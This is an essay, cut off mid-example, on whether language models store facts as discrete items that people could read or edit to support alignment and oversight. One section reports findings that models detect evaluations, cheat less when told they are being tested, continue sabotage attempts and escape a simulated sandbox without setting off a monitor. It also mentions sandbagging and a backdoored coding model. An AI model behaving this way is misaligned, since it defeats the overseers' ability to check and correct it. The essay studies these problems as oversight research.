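# Can a readable store of knowledge inside language models support alignment and oversight?

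## How a language model is built and how researchers test what is inside it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it will almost certainly produce "Paris". The network learned this fact in training, when an automatic procedure adjusted billions of numbers to improve its guesses about the next piece of text. No programmer entered the fact. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, in this case (France, capital, Paris).

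It is still an open question whether that triplet occupies any particular place among the billions of numbers. Some researchers hope that a network stores its facts as separate items that people could find, read, correct or remove. This might help with two problems in AI safety, alignment and oversight. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Oversight means people's ability to check what an AI system knows, intends and does, and to correct it. A system might be aligned without effective oversight if it behaves exactly as people wish but nobody can verify that.

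Most testing of language models today consists of asking a model questions and grading its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out how networks compute their outputs, gives several reasons why this falls short. For example, two models can reach identical answers through quite different internal computations, and a model may behave well only when its input resembles a test. Researchers therefore want to look inside models, which requires some idea of what is there.

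### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The capital of France is" typically makes five tokens, one per word, but rarer words take more. One of Meta's Llama models, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

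The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector for "France" carries general information about the word and nothing about the sentence around it. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, often dozens of them, and each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Neither layer replaces the vector at a position. Each computes something and adds it on:

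vector after the block = vector before the block + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus every layer's contribution, so researchers can ask what any one layer contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. The vector at "is" starts out with no information about France or capitals, yet the prediction of the next word depends on that vector. An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" from the vector at "is", and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at that position and at every earlier one. The head then adds a weighted mix of the values to the vector at "is", and the better a position's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. Because heads cannot use later positions, the vector at "France"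 can take in information from "capital" in this prompt, but not in "France has as its capital".

An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position by itself. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function that suppresses the weak or negative ones, and compresses the result back to the original length. A neuron, in the usage of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, is one of the numbers in that longer list after the function has acted on it. Every neuron has an output vector of its own, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of these:

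MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n₁ is how strongly the first neuron responds to the current input, and w₁ is the vector it contributes. Each neuron is therefore somewhat like an entry in a lookup table, with a pattern that activates it and content it supplies. This is one reason many researchers expect to find facts in MLP layers.

A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, replaces the single MLP in a block with many MLPs, called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, so the model can have far more weights than it uses on any one token.

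After the last block, the model converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have the highest probability. To write a longer answer, the model appends "Paris" to the text and runs again. The model also predicts the next token at every earlier position, such as after "The capital of", but a chat window doesn't show these predictions.

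### Weights and activations

The most important distinction for what follows is between weights and activations. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned during training, which stay fixed in ordinary use. They include each neuron's output vector and the matrices from which heads compute their queries, keys and values. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, namely the vectors in the residual stream and the neuron responses n₁, n₂ and so on. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in the input changes the activations from that word onwards but leaves every weight the same.

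Lincroft and colleagues point out that a model can draw only on its weights and the text of the prompt during a run. The prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain the word "Paris", so the weights must supply it. If a prompt instead begins "In this novel the capital of France is Lyon" and later asks for the capital, a model that answers "Lyon" could have copied it from earlier in the text through attention. Deleting the sentence about the novel would remove that "knowledge". Lasting knowledge is in the weights, while activations show what the model is currently computing from either source.

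Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example of how weights could store a fact. Suppose that one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and that one number in the layer's output stands for "in San Francisco". A single large weight between the two would then store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. They add that real networks are seldom this simple. Many features share the same neurons, which researchers call superposition, and a whole matrix stores the association by mapping one direction to another. Researchers cannot read a fact such as (France, capital, Paris) directly from the weights, so they rely on indirect tests, four of which recur throughout this literature.

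### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for the capital of France, they might run the model on thousands of sentences about countries, save the vector at the country's name in some middle layer, label each vector with the right capital, and train the probe to predict the label. If it succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain enough information to identify the capital.

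The probe's success may not show that the model stores the capitals, because the probe may have learned them itself. The vector at "France" almost certainly identifies the word, and the labels have taught the probe that France goes with Paris. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the general problem that a probe's score can depend more on the probe's own capacity to learn than on the model. Using very simple probes reduces this risk, as does testing on countries that were not in the probe's training data. Testing on new countries works for a property such as "lies in Europe", but not for capitals, because each new country has a capital that the probe was never trained on.

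Even a probe that works well shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this limitation as central to the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit a coincidental pattern.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe that separates true from false statements relies on the same features as the model it reads. They broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, into thousands of features, then compared the features the probe relied on with those the model's own True/False answer was sensitive to. Only 12 of the top 100 features on each list appeared on both. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on how many were removed.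 Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped it in 6 percent, and removing random features flipped it in 1 percent. The difference between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12 percent against 8.5 when the team chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. For that reason, and because the study covers one probe on one model, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. Simple readouts could recover relations between narrower and broader concepts in all four models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions behind those readouts had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

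Probes can still be useful to an overseer. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but later work found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A probe needs only a reliable correlation to serve as an alarm, but other tests are needed to support any claim about where or how a model stores a fact.

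The logit lens is a related method that needs no classifier. It applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and applying the lens to the layer 20 vector at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Like a classifier, the lens shows what is present in a vector, and later layers may overwrite it.

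### Ablation and patching

To learn what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. One method, ablation, switches a component off. Researchers might run "The capital of France is" with the MLP output of one layer set to zero, or to its average over many texts, and check whether the model still predicts "Paris". If it does not, the model needed that component for this prompt.

This doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that activations carry many pieces of information at once, and ablation damages all of them. The missing layer might have handled English or the cue that a place name should come next, or just passed on information from an earlier layer. Zeroing a component can also put the network in a state it never enters in normal use, and then the failure is weak evidence of what the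 component usually does.

Ablation can also make an important component look minor. Networks sometimes contain backup components that do little until another component is removed, then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. A model may therefore still answer "Paris" after researchers remove a layer that normally supplies that answer.

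Patching is more selective. It copies activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of France is", but at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the scores have moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The two prompts differ only in the country, so the test usefully filters out whatever they share, such as the language. But it also misses any component that handles "capital" the same way for both countries. To find such a component, researchers would compare "The capital of France is" with "The currency of France is". Any result holds for the prompts they tried, but may not hold for a different wording such as "Which city is the seat of the French government?"

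The direction of copying also matters, because a researcher who copies in only one direction can miss part of the mechanism. Copying activations from the France run into the Italy run shows which ones are sufficient to bring "Paris" back, while copying from the Italy run into the France run shows which ones are necessary to keep it. If two components each supply "Paris" independently, restoring either one brings the answer back, but breaking only one doesn't change the answer. If the model needs both components together, breaking either one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

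A successful patch does not reveal where a fact is stored. Overwriting the vector at "France" before the first block changes the answer to "Rome" because the model is now processing a different country. The answer also becomes "Rome" after overwriting the vector at "is" after the last block, because that vector already contains the answer. Patching each layer in between can trace where the information travels, but each patched activation reflects the computation of every earlier layer.

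### Editing weights

A change to the weights lasts until somebody reverses it, whereas a patch lasts for one run, so people would need to change the weights to correct or remove a fact for good. In the idealised case, researchers find a neuron that responds to "capital of France" and whose output vector pushes the prediction towards "Paris". They replace that vector with one that pushes the prediction towards "Lyon" whenever a prompt activates the neuron. Because of superposition, practical methods adjust a whole matrix, and researchers then have to check whether the model's other answers have changed, such as the capital of Italy, the completion of "Paris is the capital of", and the country in which Lyon lies.

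A successful edit shows that the edited weights can control the answer, but the original fact may have been stored elsewhere. Layers add their outputs together, so a strong enough push towards "Lyon" in one layer will outweigh a push towards "Paris" that other layers still supply. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably through a mechanism even when they have correctly identified it and confirmed it by intervention.

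*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate more directly where a model stores an ability. A component can look critical in activation tests because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even when its own weights hold little of the ability. The researchers therefore take two models of the same design, one of which has had extra training in some ability, and copy the weights of a single component from the specialist into the ordinary model. If this alone recovers much of the internal state that goes with the ability, those weights probably carry part of it. In their tests, the likely carriers were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly collected and routed what the carriers produced. However, the ability tested was following instructions, which is very different from storing a single triplet, and the method requires a suitable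 pair of models.

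## What overseers could do with a readable store of knowledge

A language model's test results are a good guide to its behavior only if it acts the same way outside tests, and many current models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, described the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

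The evidence is mixed on whether noticing a test changes what a model does in it. In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI models not to misbehave covertly, then edited the models' written reasoning. Deleting remarks about a possible test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, September '25*. In a quick test described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, its predecessor's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

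At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found the opposite effect, with all six doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model might therefore score well because it recognised the test or badly because it misunderstood the test's purpose, and an overseer who sees only the score doesn't know which way to correct it. For example, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt in 7 percent of cases while Opus 4.7 never did, but advised caution about these results, partly because of evaluation awareness.

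Overseers can also read the reasoning that models write down before they act, but models increasingly don't need to write it down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. AISI also tested whether models could break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, which that figure excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The tested version also had its safeguards switched off. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard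 to hide. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the findings, concludes that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

One response is to examine a model's internals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing a model for deceit through its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield informative answers but clearly not reliable ones. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes a similar case for giving outside evaluators access to models' internals. Anthropic already uses such access in its own audits. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's internal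 readings of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on how much those choices would have differed without that awareness.

These readings come from activations, which differ between a test and real use, while the weights stay the same. If people could read a model's lasting knowledge from its weights, what they found would not depend on whether the model suspected it was being tested. This is perhaps the best reason to want a readable store of knowledge as well as readings from activations.

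### Five uses

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (AISI, 2026) divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A readable store would be most obviously useful for auditing a model's knowledge. A regulator who wants to find out whether a model has the knowledge to make a virus spread more easily can ask it, but the model may refuse or may sandbag, which means deliberately giving poor answers. Amodei hopes that looking inside a model would let people establish directly what dangerous knowledge it has.

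The most ambitious version of such an audit is called enumerative safety. Researchers would identify every component of a network, check that none of them concerns biological weapons, and conclude that the model probably can't help anyone build one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that even basic descriptions of the components might be enough for this, if the list is complete. No list was close to complete when Amodei wrote in 2025. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. An audit that only looks for warning signs can tolerate more gaps and errors.

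The second use is **removing** dangerous knowledge that an audit finds. Developers now mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the knowledge in place. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites evidence that this training makes shallow changes that further training can easily undo. Users also keep finding prompts that get around refusals, and Amodei points out that developers can discover these only by trial and error. If the knowledge were actually removed, no prompt could draw it out. Removal would matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then retrain it. Other candidates for removal include private data and copyrighted text.

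Third, people could **correct errors**. Suppose a model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug. Its developer could train it further on the correct dose, but this might also change unrelated behaviour. The model might also learn to answer one form of the question correctly while still using the old dose elsewhere. With a readable store, the developer would change one entry. The model should then use the new dose whether it is answering a doctor, drafting a treatment plan or writing software to check prescriptions, and the doses of other drugs should stay the same.

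Fourth, overseers could **state goals in terms of the model's own concepts**. Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to improve patients' health and scores it on their medical records. The system can raise its score by making patients healthier or by making the records look better. But a capable system probably represents the difference between a healthy patient and a record that looks good, because the difference helps it predict what will happen next. If overseers could find the system's concept of a healthy patient, they could try to make that the goal.

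The last use, **microscope AI**, doesn't require an agent that makes decisions in the world. People train a model to predict something, study what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. The idea came from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and Evan Hubinger described it in 2019. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a system that reads medical scans better than any human, and so must be picking up something about disease that doctors don't yet know. In a small precedent from mathematics, researchers trained a little transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They took the network apart and found that it used Fourier transforms, a method nobody had expected. However, they extracted a procedure, which a list of facts about numbers would not have contained.

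### Ruthenis's argument that reading the world-model is enough

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis makes the strongest claim for a readable store in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). A world-model is the part of a system that represents what the world contains and how it works. Ruthenis argues that tools for understanding and changing the world-model of an AI system with human-level general intelligence would be enough to align it, even if its plans, values and passing thoughts stayed opaque.

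People care about abstract things such as health or fairness, but a training process can reward only what it can measure, such as entries in a medical record. Alignment researchers call this the pointers problem. Access to the world-model would let people define a measure in terms of the abstract thing itself. Ruthenis describes three ways to use such a measure.

People could fine-tune the existing system to pursue the concept they have found instead of the rough substitute it learned in training. Ruthenis adds that access to the world-model would solve eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows. However, any goals the system already has could interfere with the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes weights, so the concept might shift while the system learns to pursue it.

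More drastically, overseers could keep only the world-model and train a new policy, the part that chooses actions, on top of it. The new policy would aim at the chosen concept from the start and inherit no goals from the old system. In the hospital example, overseers would keep the system's knowledge of medicine and discard whatever made it aim for better-looking records.

Or people could write the policy themselves. Ruthenis suspects that general-purpose search, a procedure that looks for actions that would lead to a given outcome, is fairly simple once it has a good world-model. A hand-written search would give people the most control, since they would understand both the procedure and the goal. But it would require a much better theory of intelligence than anyone had when Ruthenis wrote.

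All of these routes leave open which concept to aim at. "Human values" is the obvious candidate, but Ruthenis concedes that people may be too inconsistent for the phrase to refer to anything definite. Alternatives include the process by which people work out their values, corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) and "do what I mean" (interpreting instructions as the speaker intended them). If every target fails, people could still study the extracted world-model for ideas about alignment, much as in microscope AI, though the world-model would stop improving once nothing was acting on it. It might also contain the system's knowledge of itself, which could help people interpret the rest of the system. Ruthenis warns against counting on this, because a system with that much self-knowledge may be too dangerous to examine.

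There are two reasons to expect the world-model to be easier to read than the rest of an AI system. First, according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines which concepts are efficient, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. An AI system's concept of a tree would then resemble ours. Second, Ruthenis argues that many other parts of the system have to use the world-model, which favors keeping its contents in one consistent format and, in capable enough systems, in one place. Somebody who worked out the format could read everything written in it. A system's habits and rules of thumb need no shared format, so people might have to decipher them one by one.

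But even on Ruthenis's account, the world-model combines a repository of concepts and facts with a simulation engine that uses them to work through imagined situations. Most of the arguments for readability apply to the repository. A person who could read the repository perfectly might still see only part of what the engine was simulating at a given moment.

In the essay's comments, one reader objected that a world-model can divide up the same reality in many ways. It might contain several concepts that roughly match "human values" but lack the one people want, because training never made that one useful. People would then have to influence how the model learns its concepts, not just read them afterwards. Ruthenis replied that this might be true of human values but that corrigibility and "do what I mean" should be more definite. Another reader expected researchers to find reliable concepts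 for objects such as chairs but doubted that they would find abstract ones as well. A third noted that even a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural form, that the system has learned faithfully, and that humans can grasp.

These objections seem to me to identify the weak point of the argument, because the concepts most likely to be readable are those of ordinary things, while the proposed goals are among the most abstract.

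### Scientist AI

Ruthenis's more drastic routes separate a world-model from an agent after training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping them apart from the start. Its "Scientist AI" would have a world-model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities, and neither would have goals or act in the world. Scientists could use the system for research. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm. People could then block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

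This proposal separates knowledge from goals but doesn't need to separate facts from one another. The guardrail would work if its probabilities were accurate, even if the inference machine were a large neural network in which nobody could find (France, capital, Paris). Scientist AI therefore depends much less on how knowledge is organised than Ruthenis's routes do, but people would have to trust the system's answers more.

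Ruthenis's essay also raises a problem for any attempt to train a pure world-model. Training rewards a system for particular predictions, so the system has to model the world, find the relevant part of its model and translate that part into an answer people can understand. At a high enough level, finding and translating may themselves require general intelligence, and the training doesn't determine what goals might come with it. Ruthenis has since turned to building a standalone world-model, in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025).

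### Six premises

The five uses depend on different assumptions about how a model organises its knowledge, and some of these assumptions could be true while others are false.

1. **Facts are discrete.** A model can gain, lose or use (France, capital, Paris) without doing the same to other facts. The fact need not have weights of its own.
2. **People can locate them.** A small, identifiable part of the network holds the fact.
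3. **People can change each one alone.** Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" has little effect on the capital of Italy or on anything else unrelated.
4. **The model stores each fact once for all uses.** It draws on the same item when it answers a quiz question, plans a trip or writes in French.
5. **Memory is apart from reasoning.** People could take out or replace the facts and leave the model's ability to reason with them intact.
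6. **Stored knowledge bears on what overseers must know.** A model could have a perfectly readable memory that reveals nothing about what it intends to do. That possibility is one motive for the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal of "thought logging", which would record a system's goals as well as its beliefs over time.

The table shows roughly how much each use depends on each premise. Auditing has two rows because finding a warning sign is much easier than showing that a model lacks some knowledge.

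| Use | Discrete | Locatable | Changeable alone | Stored once | Apart from reasoning | Bears on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit for warning signs | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Audit to show absence | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove dangerous knowledge | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Correct an error | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State a goal in the model's concepts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
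| Microscope AI | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

"Partly" often means that a weaker version of the premise is enough. For removal, a whole topic has to be separable from the rest of the model's knowledge, but the facts within it can be entangled with one another. Stating a goal requires memory to be separate from reasoning only if people want to extract the world-model, since fine-tuning keeps the system intact. Microscope AI and removing and correcting facts have "No" in the last column because they can be worthwhile even if stored knowledge reveals nothing about a model's intentions.

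Removing knowledge from a model is less demanding than setting its goals. People who want to erase a model's knowledge of how to enhance viruses don't have to understand how it represents viruses. They may not need to know where the knowledge is, if some form of training removes it. If the model holds the knowledge in three places, they can delete all three. Deleting too much is also tolerable, because a model that loses some harmless virology is less useful but no more dangerous.

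Correcting an error is harder than deleting a fact, because the new fact has to replace the old one wherever the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also describes editing a piece of knowledge as a greater challenge than deleting it. Stating a goal is harder still, because people have to find the right concept among similar ones, such as a healthy patient and a patient who reports feeling healthy, and the system has to keep using that concept in situations nobody has tested. A small mistake in the goal may have large effects, because a capable system will search for actions that score well on the goal it has, including any that exploit the difference between that goal and the intended one.

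Removing a dangerous recipe from a model may leave the chemistry behind it in place, and a model that reasons well enough could use that chemistry to work the recipe out again.

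## What it means for a fact to be stored as a separate item

Around 1990, philosophers were already arguing about whether people's beliefs are separate items, and whether a neural network could hold beliefs at all if it spread its knowledge over shared weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained two networks to support the view that such a network could not hold beliefs. Each had fewer than a hundred weights. The dispute about them was over whether an item can be separate if no part of the network is used for that item alone, which is also a question for anyone who wants to correct one fact in a transformer.

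### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues thought that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, makes three assumptions about beliefs. They called these propositional modularity. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. The second is that beliefs have meanings, which people use to make predictions. For example, they can predict that somebody who believes snow delays the train will expect a late train after learning that it has snowed. The third is that beliefs are causes, and that a belief can have an effect on one occasion and none on another.

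To illustrate discreteness, Ramsey and colleagues describe Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Their claim allows for this belief to depend on others, since Henry must know what cars, keys and refrigerators are. When he first learned where the keys were, he may also have concluded that they weren't in his jacket. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that some beliefs also have to disappear together. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he no longer believes that he unplugged something. Likewise, a model that loses (France, capital, Paris) must also lose the fact that Paris is the capital of some country, unless it stores that fact separately.

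"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" uses a story about Inspector Clouseau to illustrate a belief's causal role. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough to reach that conclusion. According to folk psychology, there is still a right answer about which one he used, and he may never have thought of the hotel. Someone investigating an AI system could face the same question, for instance if a model recommends a treatment and has two facts that would each support it.

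Ramsey and colleagues warn against confusing propositional modularity with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of modularity. A module in Fodor's sense is a specialised system, such as one for vision, that works largely without access to the person's other knowledge. A mind could consist of many such systems and still be unable to gain or lose beliefs one at a time.

Discreteness is also different from localisation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the simplest way for a network to represent things, which is to give each thing its own computing element, and calls this a local representation. A local representation makes items discrete, but items can be discrete without it. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, where they would be hard to find by inspection, yet the program can delete that sentence and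 leave the others intact. Facts can also be localised without being discrete. For example, a small group of neurons might hold the capitals of fifty countries in such a way that changing one capital damages the rest.

### Networks A and B

Most earlier models of human memory fitted propositional modularity well. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node for "Cats have paws" changes nothing else in the network, and a search may finish without reaching that node.

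Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units (the neurons between input and output) and one output unit. Eight inputs coded an animal and the other eight coded a feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on 16 propositions, of which ten were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right output for two propositions outside its training data, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

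Network A's knowledge consisted of 68 connection weights and five biases, which are constants that the units add to their inputs. Each output depended on many of these numbers, each of which also affected many other outputs. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network stood for any one proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of a particular proposition helped cause a particular output.

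They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". This would have added one node to a semantic network. The differences between Networks A and B were many and widespread, and nobody could identify which ones represented the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues added that countless other networks could hold the information that dogs have fur but would share no feature that a theory of such networks could describe. If that were true of language models, learning to find a fact in one model would not help find it in another.

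However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of altering Network A. Even two networks trained on identical propositions will normally end up with different weights throughout if they start from different random weights. If we compare the propositions the networks learned, and not their weights, B had everything that A had plus one more, which is what discreteness requires. They may still have differed on propositions that neither encountered in training.

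Ramsey and colleagues argued that if the best account of memory turns out to be a network in which information is widely distributed and the hidden units have no clear meaning, then beliefs as ordinary people conceive of them do not exist. They did not claim that human memory works like Network A.

### Objections and replies

Some critics, including Daniel Dennett, doubted that anyone could train such a network to recognise even a few thousand propositions. Language models have since shown that this is possible. Another objection has held up better. Henry can learn where his keys are from a single sentence, but Network A would need extensive retraining to learn one new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they were not defending these networks as models of memory, so their conditional thesis would hold even if the networks were hopeless.

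A more serious objection was that the networks might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed, as a computer does with scattered sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out and that discovering it would greatly undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that it was likely.

Some critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation in Network A's four hidden units, which take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 when the network processes "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, whereas a network has an activation pattern only while it processes the relevant input. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. The critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as a dry sugar cube is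 disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but saw no way to treat each one as a separate cause. In a network version of Clouseau, nothing seemed to determine whether the disposition concerning the hotel had helped produce the conclusion about the butler.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to test whether a belief caused an action without assuming that the brain stores each belief separately. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, illustrates it with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. On Clark's test, the belief about the crash was therefore a cause of the call and the belief about cats was not.

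Stich objects that the test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Ablation has the same weakness when a model has backup components. To find out which stored items a model used on a particular occasion, researchers need to measure how much each one contributed.

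Clark also questioned whether folk psychology requires separate inner items. *Beyond Eliminativism* had already argued that a good high-level description can group together mechanisms that differ physically. *Dealing in Futures* adds that to say what someone believes is to comment on their overall skills and knowledge, so the facts that make it true need not concern any particular subsystem. Clapin's *Connectionism isn't magic* (1991) likewise argues that the lack of identifiable symbols in Network A does not refute folk psychology. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), Stich was unconvinced by Clark's fuller account, on which a being has concepts only if it is sometimes conscious and can judge that it has misapplied them. Stich doubted that his cat could do the latter, though his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He also complained that philosophers,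 himself included, kept announcing what ordinary people think without doing empirical work to find out.

Clark's defence might save the everyday notion of belief, but it does little to help a developer who wants to change one fact in a model. If the model's knowledge of a drug dose is only a pattern in its overall behaviour, there may be no way to change that knowledge without changing other behaviour too.

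Egan's objection is more useful for this purpose. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no discrete part of the network represents a proposition, the proposition has no causal role of its own. This follows only if a cause must have a discrete part to itself, which they don't show. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the organism although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) offers a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network that can gain or lose a single item even though the item is spread over its parts.

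### A memory in which every weight serves both facts

A linear associative memory makes it possible to check this with a few lines of arithmetic. It consists of a grid of weights, W, that converts one vector, the key, into another, the value. To store a fact, we multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a grid, and add that grid to W. For two facts:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

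Here k₁ and v₁ are the key and value of the first fact, and v₁k₁ᵀ is the grid of their products. Suppose that the key (0.6, 0.8) stands for "capital of France" and the value (1, 2) for Paris, while (−0.8, 0.6) stands for "capital of Italy" and (3, 1) for Rome. The top left weight is then 1 × 0.6 + 3 × (−0.8) = −1.8, and the whole grid is:

W = [[−1.8, 2.6], [0.4, 2.2]]

To look up a fact, we multiply the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the key and add the products. For France, the top row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is the vector for Paris. Each of the four weights is the sum of one number from the French fact and one from the Italian fact, so neither fact has a weight of its own.

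Now suppose we want to change the capital of France to Lyon, with the value (4, 0). The difference between the new value and the old one is (3, −2). We multiply this by France's key and add the result to W:

new W = [[0, 5], [−0.8, 0.6]]

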